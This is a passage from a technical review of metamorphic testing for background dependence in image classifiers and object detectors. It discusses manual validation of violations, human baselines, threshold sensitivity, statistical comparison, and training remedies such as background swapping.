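Researchers can sometimes show that a network had enough evidence for the right label. Bersch and colleagues tried to correct errors they call "found but lost", in which many patches of the picture supported the right label. Their rule sometimes replaced the top label with the runner-up, for instance when the patches supporting the runner-up formed a compact cluster. On 75,000 composites, it corrected 4,277 of these errors and made 456 correct answers wrong. They chose the rule's settings on the same composites, so the gain may be overstated, but the correct label was clearly often available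 in the network, which makes the object's ambiguity a poor excuse for those errors.

### What the 2021 manual check established

Tian and colleagues checked a sample of their violations by hand. For single-label classifiers, they accepted 64.1% of the checked violations as real for the object-corrupting relation and 96.4% for the object-preserving relation.

Two graduate students spent about 15 hours each checking violations. They first went through 200 to learn what could go wrong, then examined random samples from three single-label classifiers (NASNetLarge, ResNet101 and MobileNet) and one multi-label classifier (TResNet-XL). For each violation, they saw the original picture, its label and the edited pictures. Depending on the relation, they judged whether the edit had completely removed the object or completely preserved it.

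The students worked separately and then discussed their disagreements. Their kappa score, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.955 out of 1. The paper does not specify whether this was measured before or after the discussion.

| Relation and type of classifier | Violations | Checked | Edit as intended | Flawed edit | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object-corrupting, single-label | 1,392 | 654 | 419 (64.1%) | 224 | 11 |
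| Object-preserving, single-label | 15,198 | 1,069 | 1,030 (96.4%) | 8 | 31 |
| Object-corrupting, multi-label | 957 | 275 | 215 (78.2%) | 44 | 16 |
| Object-preserving, multi-label | 4,732 | 356 | 308 (86.5%) | 30 | 18 |

The unresolved cases count against the method. If they were excluded, the four figures would be 65.2%, 99.2%, 83.0% and 91.1%. The paper lists 34 unresolved cases in the second row, but the total allows for only 31.

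Incomplete annotations caused most of the flawed edits. In 181 of the 224 flawed single-label removals, the picture contained several target objects and the annotator had marked only some of them. One photograph labelled "confectionery" shows many sweets, but only one has a box, so the others remain after the edit and "confectionery" is still the right answer. In 32 cases, including four that also had several target objects, the box covered only part of the object. For example, the box around one drilling platform leaves out the upper half.

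Unmarked objects do little harm to the object-preserving test, because one visible sweet is enough to justify the label. The test fails when the box cuts off an essential part of the object. In one picture labelled "car wheel", the box contains the centre of the wheel but not the whole tyre.

These results mean the rates reported earlier need correcting. NASNetLarge broke the object-corrupting relation for 2.00% of its correct answers, but only 65.0% of its checked violations came from a proper edit, so its corrected rate is about 1.3%. The object-preserving rates hardly change.

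However, the students checked only the pictures, not the reasons for the classifier's answers. A "true positive" means that the edit did what the researchers intended and the answer broke the rule, not that the original answer depended on the background. If a grey fill changed a classifier's answer through missingness bias, the students would still have counted a true positive as long as the object was intact. The 96.4% is therefore good evidence that the edits were sound, but it doesn't mean that 96.4% of the violations reveal a reliance on backgrounds.

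The check also leaves out false negatives, which are answers that depend on the background but pass the test. Tian and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that it is hard to tell what an answer is based on. The test could have a precision of 96.4% whether it catches nearly all background-dependent answers or only a small fraction. One way to estimate the fraction would be to train a classifier on pictures with a planted background cue, confirm that it relies on the cue, and count how many of its answers the test catches.

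### Can people still name the object?

The students knew the label and had seen the original picture, so their judgment doesn't show whether someone who saw only the edited picture could name the object. Researchers who generate test images with software have studied this more directly, but their tools usually alter the object or the whole picture, not just the background.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked 220 people to label pictures from five such tools. Two people judged each picture, and the researchers discarded those on which the two disagreed about validity. They call a picture *valid* if people can confidently give it one of the labels in the task, even if it looks unrealistic. A valid picture can still have the wrong label, so they also checked whether people chose the label of the picture from which the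 tool had started. Averaged over the tools, the results were:

| Kind of picture | Valid | Valid pictures that kept their label |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96% | 79% |
| House numbers | 81% | 38% |
| ImageNet photographs | 88% | 93% |

The ImageNet figures come from only 20 pictures per tool, all of which started as pictures of pizza. The danger is clearest with the house numbers. Of the pictures made by one tool, Sinvad, 90% were valid, but only 9% of the valid ones kept their label. Sinvad had turned most of the fives into other digits, so a classifier that read one of the changed pictures as a 1 could well be right.

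The figure is low partly because the tools search for pictures on which the classifier's answer differs from the original label, and the easiest way to get a different answer is to change the digit. A search for the worst background could be similarly biased toward composites in which the object is hard for anyone to see.

Automatic checks are not yet a good substitute for people. Riccio and Tonella tested two programs that reject pictures unlike those in the training data, and the programs agreed with people 78% of the time. For ImageNet, both programs accepted every picture, although the two human judges had rejected four of the ten Sinvad pictures they agreed on.

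Later work has made human judgment part of the score. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) counts the misclassified pictures that people consider valid, and how many of those also keep their label. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) adds a realism rating and an ambiguity score, which is the share of pictures for which people were unsure whether the label still applied. The paper suggests that a cartoon-like picture may be a poor test even if people recognise the object. By that standard, an object on a plain grey background would also be questionable, though it would be valid under Riccio and Tonella's definition.

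For background edits, a human baseline would show how many changed answers are unavoidable. The nearest existing figures are from Zhu and colleagues, whose volunteers spent about two minutes on each image. The volunteers' first guess for a cropped object was wrong 19% of the time, and all five of their guesses were wrong 4% of the time. Some of these errors may come from having to remember 127 labels, but others probably involve objects that nobody could identify without the scene. A changed answer on those objects should not count as a fault.

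People who see a picture for 80 milliseconds make mistakes that they would correct with a second look, so such experiments are useful for comparing how people and networks process a scene. But to find out whether the edited picture still contains enough information, the tester should show people only that version, give them as long as they need, and let them answer "unsure".

With such a baseline and the controls described earlier, a tester can often separate the possible causes of a changed or unchanged answer, although several may apply to the same picture:

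| Cause | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model fault | A sharp picture of a mouse gets the label "soap" beside a washbasin | People name the object easily in the edited picture, and pasting it onto another desk does not change the classifier's answer |
| Edit artefact | A worm behind black squares gets the label "crossword puzzle" | The answer also changes when the tester pastes the object back onto its own background, or it depends on how the tester blanks out the region |
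| Annotation error | "Confectionery" remains the answer because unmarked sweets are still visible | Comparing the two pictures shows that part of the object is missing or that a target object remains |
| Reasonable use of context | A blurred oval is "mouse" on a desk and "soap" beside a washbasin | People cannot name the object without the scene, or their answers change in the same way |

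## How much does the verdict depend on the threshold?

The share of answers that fail a background test depends heavily on the cut-offs the tester chooses. When Tian and colleagues retested one classifier with more fill colours, its count of object-preserving violations rose by 23%. In a test of screw detectors, loosening the limit on how far a box may shift cut one detector's violation rate from 70% to 0.1%. The models' ranking usually changes less than their rates, but two models can swap places. No study seems to vary all these cut-offs for background edits, so part of the evidence comes from related tests.

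### How far a score must fall

In their 2021 object-corrupting test, Tian and colleagues counted any drop in a classifier's certainty as a pass, even one from 0.95 to 0.94. A stricter rule might require certainty to fall by half. The lenient rule helps explain why no ImageNet classifier in the study failed on more than 2% of the images it had classified correctly.

A classifier that ignored the object would still pass about half of these tests, because painting over the mouse would move its certainty up or down by chance. If we take that figure literally, a violation rate of 2% would mean that about 4% of the answers ignored the object. The study does not report how far the certainty fell in the pairs that passed, so we can't tell how many would fail a stricter rule.

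The 2019 score has the opposite problem. As explained earlier, an answer that stays in first place after every removal cannot score above 0.5, and Tian and colleagues count any score of 0.5 or less as low. Suppose the probability of "mouse" stays at 0.9 on every new background and falls to 0.3 at every removal, but "mouse" still ranks first. The answer satisfies both 2021 relations, but its score is exactly 0.5 and so counts as low.

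One edit out of 38 can reverse this verdict. Suppose "mouse" drops to second place when the tester paints the object red, and stays first after the other 12 removals. The removing term for red is 0.33 and its weight is 1/27, which adds 0.012 to the removing average and 0.006 to the score. The score is then 0.506, so the answer no longer counts as low-scoring. A cut-off of 0.4 would have accepted the answer either way, and would fit the students' ratings better, since the students seldom objected to answers that scored between 0.4 and 0.5.

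### Voting across several edits

When a tester makes several edits of each photograph, a voting rule has to turn the results into one verdict. Suppose there are three edits and each one flips the label of 10% of the photographs. If the three flips are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. The chance of at least two is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%, and the chance of all three is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If the same photographs flip every time, the voting rule makes no difference:

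| A photograph fails if the label flips for | Independent flips | Same photographs flip each time |
|---|---|---|
| any of the three edits | 27.1% | 10% |
| at least two | 2.8% | 10% |
| all three | 0.1% | 10% |

Real classifiers fall somewhere between the two columns, so a tester who reports all three counts also shows how much the choice of fill matters. The further apart the counts are, the more often a photograph fails with some colours but not others. The 2021 study gives only the number of photographs that fail with at least two of the three colours.

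*SANE* (2026) presents a method that creates metamorphic tests for language models that grade text. The method keeps a group of tests if at least 6 of 10 sampled cases pass a validity check. With that threshold, it found 31 groups that revealed faults, compared with 10 for a rival method. When all 10 cases had to pass, the counts were 8 and 7. The new method stayed ahead at every threshold from 5 to 10, but the size of its lead depended almost entirely on the threshold.

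### Three colours or fifteen

In the earlier comparison of 3 fill colours with 15, VGG16's object-preserving violations rose from 5,394 to 6,612, which Tian and colleagues call a minor difference.

They based their conclusion on a chi-square test, which showed that the two sets of verdicts are strongly associated. The strength of the association was 0.835 for the object-preserving relation and 0.743 for the object-corrupting one, where 1 would be perfect. But verdicts can be strongly associated without agreeing, just as two thermometers can rise and fall together perfectly even if one always reads three degrees too high.

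The individual verdicts give a clearer picture:

| VGG16's correct answers | Object-preserving | Object-corrupting |
|---|---|---|
| Violation with both sets of colours | 5,145 | 169 |
| Only with 15 colours | 1,467 | 52 |
| Only with 3 colours | 249 | 63 |
| With neither | 28,773 | 35,323 |

For the object-preserving relation, nearly all the disagreements go one way, which is unlikely to be chance. This is most likely because the added colours disturb VGG16 more than black, grey and white do. The result also shows that the colours do not act independently. If each colour flipped a random 10% of the labels, going from 2 of 3 colours to 8 of 15 would have reduced the rate from 2.8% to about 0.003%.

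For the object-corrupting relation, the total hardly changes (232 with 3 colours and 221 with 15), but the photographs do. Of the 284 that broke the relation in at least one version, only 169 (60%) did so in both. The study's rates for this relation may therefore be fairly stable, while a list of the photographs that failed would depend a good deal on the colours. (The main results give 259 violations for VGG16 with three colours, 27 more than this comparison, and the paper does not explain the gap.)

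### How much change to tolerate

Many outputs are numbers, and requiring them to stay exactly the same would produce an error for nearly every edit, so the tester has to allow some difference. A wider tolerance reduces false alarms but misses more real faults. *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) proves this for metamorphic tests in general. Every verdict compares a number with the same tolerance, so tightening the tolerance can only make more correct programs fail and fewer faulty ones pass.

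Networks that steer cars are a good example, because there is rarely just one safe steering angle. Researchers tested three such networks by adding fog, blur and other changes to driving photographs. An answer passed if

(human driver's angle − network's angle on the edited photograph)² ≤ λ × MSE,

where MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original photographs and λ is a number the tester chooses. If the errors on the originals average 16 square degrees, λ = 1 allows a deviation of 4 degrees, λ = 5 allows 8.9 degrees and λ = 10 allows 12.6 degrees. The number of failures fell steeply:

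| λ | Failures after simple edits such as blur | Failures after adding fog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 |

With λ = 1, simple edits seem to cause far more trouble than fog, and with λ = 5 they seem to cause far less. Many of the simple edits evidently caused small deviations, while fog often caused large ones. (The figures for simple edits leave out those that changed the average error too much, a filter with a threshold of its own.)

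The researchers settled on λ = 5, checked the failures by hand, and found that 130 of about 6,300 (2%) were false alarms. This suggests the tolerance was wide enough, but it could have been too wide, because they did not check how many dangerous answers had passed.

### Cut-offs for labels

Even when the only rule is that a single-label classifier's label must stay the same, the formula from Kalita and Singh implies that each photograph has its own threshold, set by the gap between the two highest label scores.

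In multi-label classification, the model predicts every label whose probability is above a shared cut-off. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "motorcycle" from 0.60 to 0.45. With a cut-off of 0.5 the label disappears, with 0.4 it stays, and with 0.7 it is absent both before and after the edit. A change counts only if the cut-off lies between the old and the new probability. If we averaged the result over every cut-off from 0 to 1, this change would count 15% of the time, which is the size of the fall. Trying many cut-offs therefore helps to show how large a change is, which a single cut-off can't do.

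*Semantic F1 Scores* (2025) tests text classifiers that assign several labels, using nine cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.9. It compares the ordinary F1 score, which combines precision and recall, with a version that gives partial credit for a label close in meaning to the right one. The partial-credit version changed more smoothly as the cut-off moved and ranked the models more consistently. In a background test, partial credit would penalize a change from "car" to "truck" less than a change from "car" to "dog".

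### Cut-offs for boxes

The IoU threshold determines how far a detector's box can move before it counts as a different box. If a square box of width *w* slides sideways by *d* pixels, the IoU between the old box and the new one is (*w* − *d*)/(*w* + *d*). This gives the largest shift that still passes:

| IoU threshold | Box 100 pixels wide | Box 20 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 pixels | 6.7 pixels |
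| 0.75 | 14 pixels | 2.9 pixels |
| 0.95 | 2.6 pixels | 0.5 pixels |

Wang and Su give 0.5 as an example threshold for MetaOD. At that threshold, a box can move by a third of its width without causing a violation. At 0.95, a shift of half a pixel is enough to make a small box fail, so a tester could mistake rounding for an effect of the background.

The best figures for detectors come from the screw-detection study by Isaku and colleagues, who tested three versions of a detector for a robot that refurbishes laptops. They searched for small changes to the colours on the objects themselves, so the results say nothing about backgrounds. Among the edits that left every screw correctly detected, they recorded how much the confidence changed and how much the box's IoU with the annotated box changed. They count a change of more than 0.05 as a violation. From their published counts, one can also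 work out the rates for limits of 0.01 and 0.10:

| Training pictures | Confidence changes by more than 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | IoU changes by more than 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black screws only | 65.1% | 17.8% | 7.3% | 70.4% | 10.5% | 0.1% |
| Screws and other objects | 57.3% | 9.8% | 2.6% | 75.0% | 17.5% | 2.6% |
| Screws in fixtures added | 9.0% | 0.9% | 0.02% | 22.8% | 0.02% | 0% |

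The third detector is the most stable at every limit. The ranking of the other two also stays the same when the limit changes, but it depends on the measure. The detector trained only on black screws has more violations for confidence, and the one trained on screws and other objects has more for box position. The researchers leave the choice of limit to experts in the application, since a robot that has to put a screwdriver on a screw may need more precise boxes than one that only counts screws.

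### The detector's confidence threshold

A detector's confidence threshold can turn a small drop in confidence into a lost detection and hide a large drop. With a threshold of 0.25, a box that falls from 0.26 to 0.24 disappears, while one that falls from 0.95 to 0.26 stays. Lowering the threshold may add false alarms, and in tests by Zlotnikov and colleagues it recovered only some of the lost objects.

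Using the same threshold for every detector can be unfair because a confidence of 0.2 can mean different things in different detectors. *TRUE-Colon* (2026) compared detectors for polyps (growths in the bowel) in videos. A shared threshold of 0.2 put RT-DETR at a disadvantage because that detector produces many false boxes at low thresholds. When the researchers gave each detector its own threshold, so that all had a false-positive rate of about 4–5%, RT-DETR came first, with an F1 score of 0.681 against 0.648 for YOLOv8.

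Average precision uses all the boxes, so it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but its ranking of detectors may not hold at the threshold people use. In *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026), the detector YOLO11n had the best average precision but not the best F1 score at a threshold of 0.05. At that threshold it found 1,465 apples and missed 46, but it returned 920 false boxes, so 39% of its boxes were wrong.

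Testers should use the same threshold for the original and edited pictures. *AegisBench* (2026), which tests detectors for finding missing people in aerial photographs, never readjusts thresholds for degraded images, because a rescue team has to choose one setting before a mission and a new threshold for each condition could make a detector look more robust than it is. A fixed threshold can also exaggerate a failure, so the benchmark reports average precision alongside its main results.

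For background tests, I would combine these two approaches. The tester would pick each detector's threshold on separate, unedited photographs so that all the detectors have the same false alarm rate, then use that threshold for both versions of every test image. The photographs should be separate because, as *TRUE-Colon* warns, thresholds fitted to the test images make the results look too good.

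### Showing the whole curve

A tester can plot the failure rate at every threshold instead of choosing one. For each threshold *t*, the curve shows the share of images whose output changes by more than *t*. It starts high, since almost every output changes a little, and falls as *t* grows.

Here is a constructed example in which two models swap places. Each model classifies 100 photographs, and the tester measures how much the probability of the original label falls when the background changes:

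| Fall in probability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 60 photographs | 80 photographs |
| 0.20 | 35 | 5 |
| 0.60 | 5 | 15 |

With a threshold of 0.1, A fails on 40% of the photographs and B on 20%, so B looks twice as stable. With a threshold of 0.4, A fails on 5% and B on 15%, so A looks three times as stable. The average fall is nearly the same for both (0.112 and 0.116), so it doesn't reveal that A is often affected moderately, while B is usually steady but sometimes fails badly. Someone who uses the probabilities to rank search results might prefer B, and someone who needs to avoid sudden failures might prefer A.

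Researchers studying adversarial examples have made a similar proposal. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) introduced curves that show how a classifier's errors increase with the size of the attacker's change to the image. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) showed that the ranking of classifiers can depend on the size of change chosen for the comparison, and recommended whole curves as the standard. These curves vary the strength of the edit, whereas the curve in the example varies how much the output must change to count as a failure. A background test could vary both, for instance by blanking out a quarter, half and then all of the background.

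*Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) plots a curve of the second kind. It tests a program that locates a person's joints, with edits such as filling the background with a colour close to that of skin or clothes. The error for a picture is the median distance between the expected and actual positions of the joints, divided by the person's shoulder width. The researchers had no particular application in mind and concluded that no single threshold would be meaningful, so they reported results for a wide range of thresholds.

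With a threshold of 0.01, or 1% of the shoulder width, most images failed. The failure rate dropped quickly as the threshold rose, but it never reached zero, because in some pairs the program found the person in only one of the two versions. The researchers count this as an infinite error, which fails at any threshold. A curve of failure rate against threshold can separate the failures that depend on the tester's tolerance from those that don't.

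### Using harmless edits to set a threshold

If an application requires a single threshold, the tester can base it on how much the output changes when nothing important has changed. The simplest check is to run the model twice on the same image. The pose study did this and found no difference, so none of the errors it later found came from random variation in the program.

The same network can give slightly different outputs on different systems. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025) ran the same networks with different calculation software and found tiny numerical differences at a tolerance of one millionth. In detectors, such differences could change the order of the candidate boxes and therefore which ones survived non-maximum suppression, the step that removes overlapping boxes. Sorting the boxes before this step solved the problem. Otherwise, a tester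 who runs the source image on one computer and the follow-up image on another might wrongly attribute the difference to the changed background.

The next step is to make edits that should not matter, such as pasting an object back onto its own background. Suppose a tester does this with 1,000 photographs, and the probability of the original label falls by 0.04 or less in 950 of them. A threshold of 0.04 then gives false alarms on 5% of harmless edits. If the probability falls by more than 0.04 for 180 of 1,000 objects pasted onto new scenes, the failure rate is 18%, and the new scenes account for roughly 13 points of that. This estimate assumes that the pasting itself causes no more disturbance in a new scene than in the original one, which may be too optimistic.

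The rule that the label must not change needs the same comparison, because pasting alone changed 6.6% of one classifier's answers in Li's paste-back check.

*Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) builds this idea into its verdicts on neural networks that stand in for slow scientific simulations. The method divides the size of each violation by the error expected anyway, and treats a result within that error as a question of numerical tolerance instead of a failure. It also measures how far the altered input lies outside the range where the rule applies, and attributes a violation to the network only if the violation is large and the input is within range. In an image test, a picture in which the box has cut off half of the object would be out of range.

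Fixing a threshold in advance prevents the tester from choosing one that gives a convenient result, but the threshold can still be wrong. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026) tested networks that estimate how electricity flows through a grid. With the planned threshold of one millionth, 157 of 221 combinations of a network and a relation failed. With thresholds ten times smaller and ten times larger, every network still failed at least six relations. The researchers say this supports their general conclusion but does not explain results close to the threshold, because they had not measured how much the outputs vary for harmless reasons.

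### Statistical metamorphic testing

Networks start training from random weights, so two networks trained by the same program on the same pictures can disagree about an image. If a tester compares only one network trained on the original pictures with one trained on edited pictures, the difference may come from the random starting weights rather than the edits.

Rehman and Izurieta (2025), in *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems*, address this with statistical metamorphic testing of two classifiers that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. For each metamorphic relation, they train a classifier many times on the original images and many times on edited ones, then compare the two sets of predictions for each test image. One of their seven relations is close to a background test, since it adds a small rectangle near the border of the X-ray, outside the chest.

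The simplest comparison is a vote, in which the relation fails if the most common label differs between the two groups. The researchers point out that a vote can hide a large change, so they also compare how often each label occurs, using a chi-square test, or Fisher's exact test when the counts are small. Both tests give a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the edit had no effect. The relation fails if the p-value is below a chosen level, usually 0.05.

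The first row of the table is their own example, with 30 networks in each group. The other two are constructed to show how the methods can disagree:

| "Pneumonia" on original pictures | "Pneumonia" on edited pictures | Verdict by vote | p-value (chi-square) | Verdict by test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 of 30 | 23 of 30 | pass | 0.52 | pass |
| 29 of 30 | 16 of 30 | pass | 0.0001 | fail |
| 16 of 30 | 14 of 30 | fail | 0.61 | pass |

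In the second row, the edit changes the answers of many networks, but "pneumonia" still has a narrow majority. In the third row, the majority changes because of two networks out of 30, which could easily be chance. Another method can detect smaller changes because it compares the networks' probabilities instead of their labels.

The researchers tested the method by deliberately adding faults to the programs, and it found 85.71% of them. These faults were in the code, so the figure doesn't show how well the method would detect a dependence on backgrounds. The method also requires many rounds of training, which would take a lot of computation for a large network, and it evaluates the training program more than any one finished network.

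A trained classifier usually gives the same answer each time it sees the same image, so repeating a test on one image usually won't show how much its answers vary. A tester can instead paste each object onto many backgrounds, and compare, for example, how often the classifier recognises a mouse on 30 desks and on 30 washbasins. The variation between desks shows how much difference to expect when the picture changes but the type of background doesn't.

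The significance level is also a threshold. If the tester checks 1,000 unaffected images at a level of 0.05, up to 50 would fail by chance. With enough runs, even a tiny difference becomes significant, so the tester should also report how large the difference is.

### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval shows how much a rate might vary with another sample of photographs. VGG16 broke the object-preserving relation for 15.1% of about 35,600 correct answers. The usual 95% margin is

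1.96 × √(0.151 × 0.849 / 35,600),

or about 0.4 percentage points. Using 15 colours instead of three raised the rate by 3.4 points, nine times that margin. So for a large dataset, the choice of rule can matter much more than the luck of the sample, and a narrow interval says nothing about it.

The formula also assumes that the results are independent, but results from edits of the same photograph are not. Isaku and colleagues tested their first detector on 132,400 edited pictures, but these came from only 331 originals, with 400 edits each. If a screw is hard to see in one original, the detector may fail on many of its 400 edits. A better method is to repeatedly draw photographs at random, with all their edits, and recalculate the rate each time. The spread of these rates gives an interval that reflects 331 photographs instead of 132,400.

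The threshold can also change which images are in the sample. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) studies how image classifiers keep using a visual cue after it is gone, and includes only images on which the cue initially had a strong enough effect. Raising that requirement leaves fewer images with stronger effects, and the main rates rise slightly. Similarly, if the 2019 study had required a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.5, it would have counted fewer low-scoring answers from the same models. A tester who varies a threshold should report the number of images along with the rate.

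### Does the ranking survive?

Many readers of these tests want to know which model to use, so a stable ranking may matter more to them than stable rates. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) shows how to check whether the ranking holds when the threshold changes, although it studies language models that score job applications from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counts as suitable, and the study measures how often the verdict on an application changes when the same model scores it again. The cut-off of 50 was chosen because it is the middle of the scale, so the researchers recalculated the rate at every whole-number cut-off from 5 to 95.

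GPT-6 Luna had the highest rate at all 91 cut-offs, so it ranks last whichever one is chosen. First place depended more on the cut-off. Among the models used through an online service, JEV had the lowest rate at every cut-off from 22 to 73, but GPT-6.1 Sol matched or beat it at 23 of the other 39. Few applications scored near those extreme cut-offs, and both models changed at most 1% of their verdicts there. Rates were highest where many scores lay close to the cut-off, because even a small variation then moves some of them across it.

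The same check would take little work for background tests, because the tester can reuse the saved outputs instead of running the models again. Tian's group compared 3 colours with 15 only for VGG16, so it is unknown whether the 18 classifiers would rank in the same order with 15. VGG16's rate with 15 colours is 18.6%, almost the same as the study's highest rate, 18.8% for MobileNet with three colours. A reader who compared these two figures would conclude that the classifiers are equally stable, but their rates are almost four points apart when both are tested with the same three colours.

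## Which models are more stable, and can training help?

More accurate classifiers usually change fewer of their predictions when the background is removed, although equally accurate ones can differ by several percentage points. Training on objects with swapped backgrounds can help a lot. In one test of bird classifiers, it raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and scene from 33% to 92%. But the gains tend to be largest when the test resembles the training, and one method left a model almost unable to recognise many scenes.

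### Is accuracy a good guide?

Across the 18 ImageNet classifiers of 2021, Tian and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to have lower rates of object-preserving violations (correlation −0.901). On their regression line, the violation rate falls by 0.79 percentage points for each extra percentage point of accuracy. More accurate models tended to violate the object-corrupting relation more often (correlation +0.702), but the rate rises by only 0.08 points per point of accuracy.

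The two results can both hold if a stronger model is better both at recognising the object alone and at inferring it from the scene. For example, given a photograph of a golf ball on a course, a weak classifier may need both the ball and the grass to predict "golf ball". Removing either one changes its prediction, which breaks the object-preserving relation but satisfies the object-corrupting one. A strong classifier may recognise the ball on plain grey and also infer a golf ball from an empty course with a flag, in which case it satisfies the object-preserving relation but breaks the object-corrupting one.

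The positive correlation is much less secure than the negative one. It depends largely on the two most accurate models, NASNetLarge and InceptionResNetV2. Without them, the positive correlation calculated from the published rates is only about +0.38, while the negative one hardly changes (−0.88). Annotation errors could also contribute, since a better classifier is more likely to recognise a target that the annotator forgot to mark, but they don't explain the whole trend. The manual check confirmed a similar share of the violations for each of the three models it covered, which leaves violations in about 1.3% of NASNetLarge's correct answers and 0.4% of MobileNet's.

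Part of the negative correlation probably comes from certainty. An accurate model tends to score its first label further above its second, so any disturbance flips fewer of its answers, whether or not it relies less on backgrounds. However, accurate models also face a harder test, because each model is tested only on photographs it classified correctly, and theirs include difficult ones that weaker models got wrong.

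Accuracy doesn't settle everything, as some pairs of models with nearly the same accuracy show. The last column is the rate that the regression line predicts:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Broke object-preserving relation | Predicted from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 75.0% | 11.6% | 13.7% |
| ResNet50 | 74.9% | 14.0% | 13.8% |
| NASNetMobile | 73.8% | 17.6% | 14.7% |
| VGG16 | 71.3% | 15.1% | 16.6% |
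| MobileNetV2 | 71.2% | 18.1% | 16.7% |

All three DenseNets in the study were more stable than their accuracy predicted, and all three small networks designed for phones were less stable than theirs predicted. Someone choosing a small network for a phone should therefore measure its stability directly.

### What happens during ordinary training?

Tian's group also trained VGG16 and ResNet-50 from scratch, three times each, and measured the violations every five epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training pictures). The object-preserving rate fell sharply at first and the object-corrupting rate fell slightly. Both rates levelled off at about the same time as accuracy, which ended at 72.1% for VGG16 and 76.1% for ResNet-50.

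Tian and colleagues conclude that ordinary training teaches a network to use the object up to a point and then becomes less effective. The curves also fit a simpler explanation, that stability improves only as long as accuracy does. Under either explanation, longer training of the same kind is unlikely to remove the remaining violations. The remedies below change the training pictures or the objective, which the experiment did not vary.

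### Architecture and pretraining

Newer architectures do not fall into a stable group and an unstable one. The table shows how much accuracy seven models lost between the most and the least related scenes in the test by Bersch and colleagues. The distances come from other classifiers' weights, so no model has an influence on its own test:

| Model | Type | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
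| ViT-B/16, larger input pictures | transformer | 8.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 8.8 |
| ViT-L/16 | transformer | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 10.5 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | convolutional | 11.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | transformer | 14.0 |
| ViT-S/16 | transformer | 14.2 |

Transformers appear at both ends of the table, so model size and patch size seem to matter more here than whether the network is a transformer. ViT-B/32 is about the same size as ViT-B/16 but divides the image into patches with four times the area. ViT-S/16 is a smaller network with the same patch size as ViT-B/16.

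The same study gives some evidence that a model can be good at identifying objects from scene context and still be fairly stable. BEiT and ConvNeXt models were best at naming an erased object from the scene that remained, yet they belong to the group of model families with the smallest average loss on composites (13.3 points). This evidence is weak because the group's average also includes other families.

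How a model is pretrained affects how it represents backgrounds. Zaazou and Thomas placed objects on backgrounds and tested whether each composite's embedding was close to the sum of the embeddings of the object alone and the background alone. They measured closeness by cosine, where 1 means the same direction. Across 300,000 composites and among networks of similar design, the cosine averaged 0.91 for SigLIP 2 (a newer model of CLIP's kind), 0.82 for CLIP, 0.72 to 0.75 for classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, and 0.66 for DINOv2, which learns from images without labels.

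The researchers take the high scores to mean that CLIP and SigLIP 2 keep the background as a nearly separate component. But the embeddings of such models all point in roughly the same direction, as the researchers note, and this alone raises the cosine similarity between any two images. Comparing the composite with the sums for unrelated objects and backgrounds would show how much of the score is specific to the composite. The score also doesn't measure whether the background changes the label.

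Large-scale pretraining doesn't guarantee stability either. Waterbirds is a standard test made by pasting waterbirds and landbirds onto water or land. Researchers usually report *worst-group accuracy*, a model's accuracy on the one of the four bird-background combinations where it does worst. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) measured 31.5% for a CLIP model with no training on the task. Qwen3-VL, which answers questions in words, reached 70.6% when the prompt told it to ignore the background, and did significantly worse without that instruction. The CLIP figure depends on the model version and the wording of the labels; Zaazou and Thomas obtained 51.3% with theirs.

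### Swapping backgrounds during training

The most direct remedy is to break the link between objects and scenes in the training pictures. Training one network on pictures with random backgrounds made it more accurate on such pictures but less accurate on unedited photographs. Making these pictures is also difficult because it requires cutting out thousands of objects.

Roder and Schweighofer's AutoBackSwap method automates this. A person first marks the object in a few hundred pictures, on a coarse grid of 16 by 16 squares. A small network learns from these to find the object in all the other training pictures, and an inpainting network fills the holes left by removing the objects. During training, the software pastes each object onto a random background, often after resizing, moving or rotating it. The classifier can no longer reduce its errors by learning that ducks come with water. The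 classifier needs no extra computation once it is in use.

In the hardest version of Waterbirds, every training picture shows a landbird on land or a waterbird on water. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures in the ordinary way had a worst-group accuracy of 33.4%. AutoBackSwap, which needed only 287 marked pictures, raised it to 92.2%. The best earlier method, which uses exact outlines of all the birds, reached 79.1%.

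Standard ways of varying the training images (mixing them together, pasting rectangles from one into another and changing colours) lowered worst-group accuracy to 15.9%. The researchers suspect that these changes strengthen the network's bias towards the background. If so, the training images need to show objects on backgrounds that usually go with other labels, because variety alone is not enough.

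The method worked nearly as well when too much of the picture was marked as object, but much worse when parts of the object were cut off. Filling the holes with the picture's average colour was only about 2 points worse than inpainting them.

Waterbirds is a favorable test, however, because its pictures are composites, like the training edits. Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of dogs in various places, differs more from the training edits, and the gains there varied. Worst-group accuracy rose from 34.5% to 72.5% in one of its six versions and from 51.3% to 64.3% in the hardest, but it did not improve in the easiest (89.1% before and 88.9% after). On a new set of generated vehicle pictures, it rose from 9.5% to 87.2%. None of these tests used unedited photographs.

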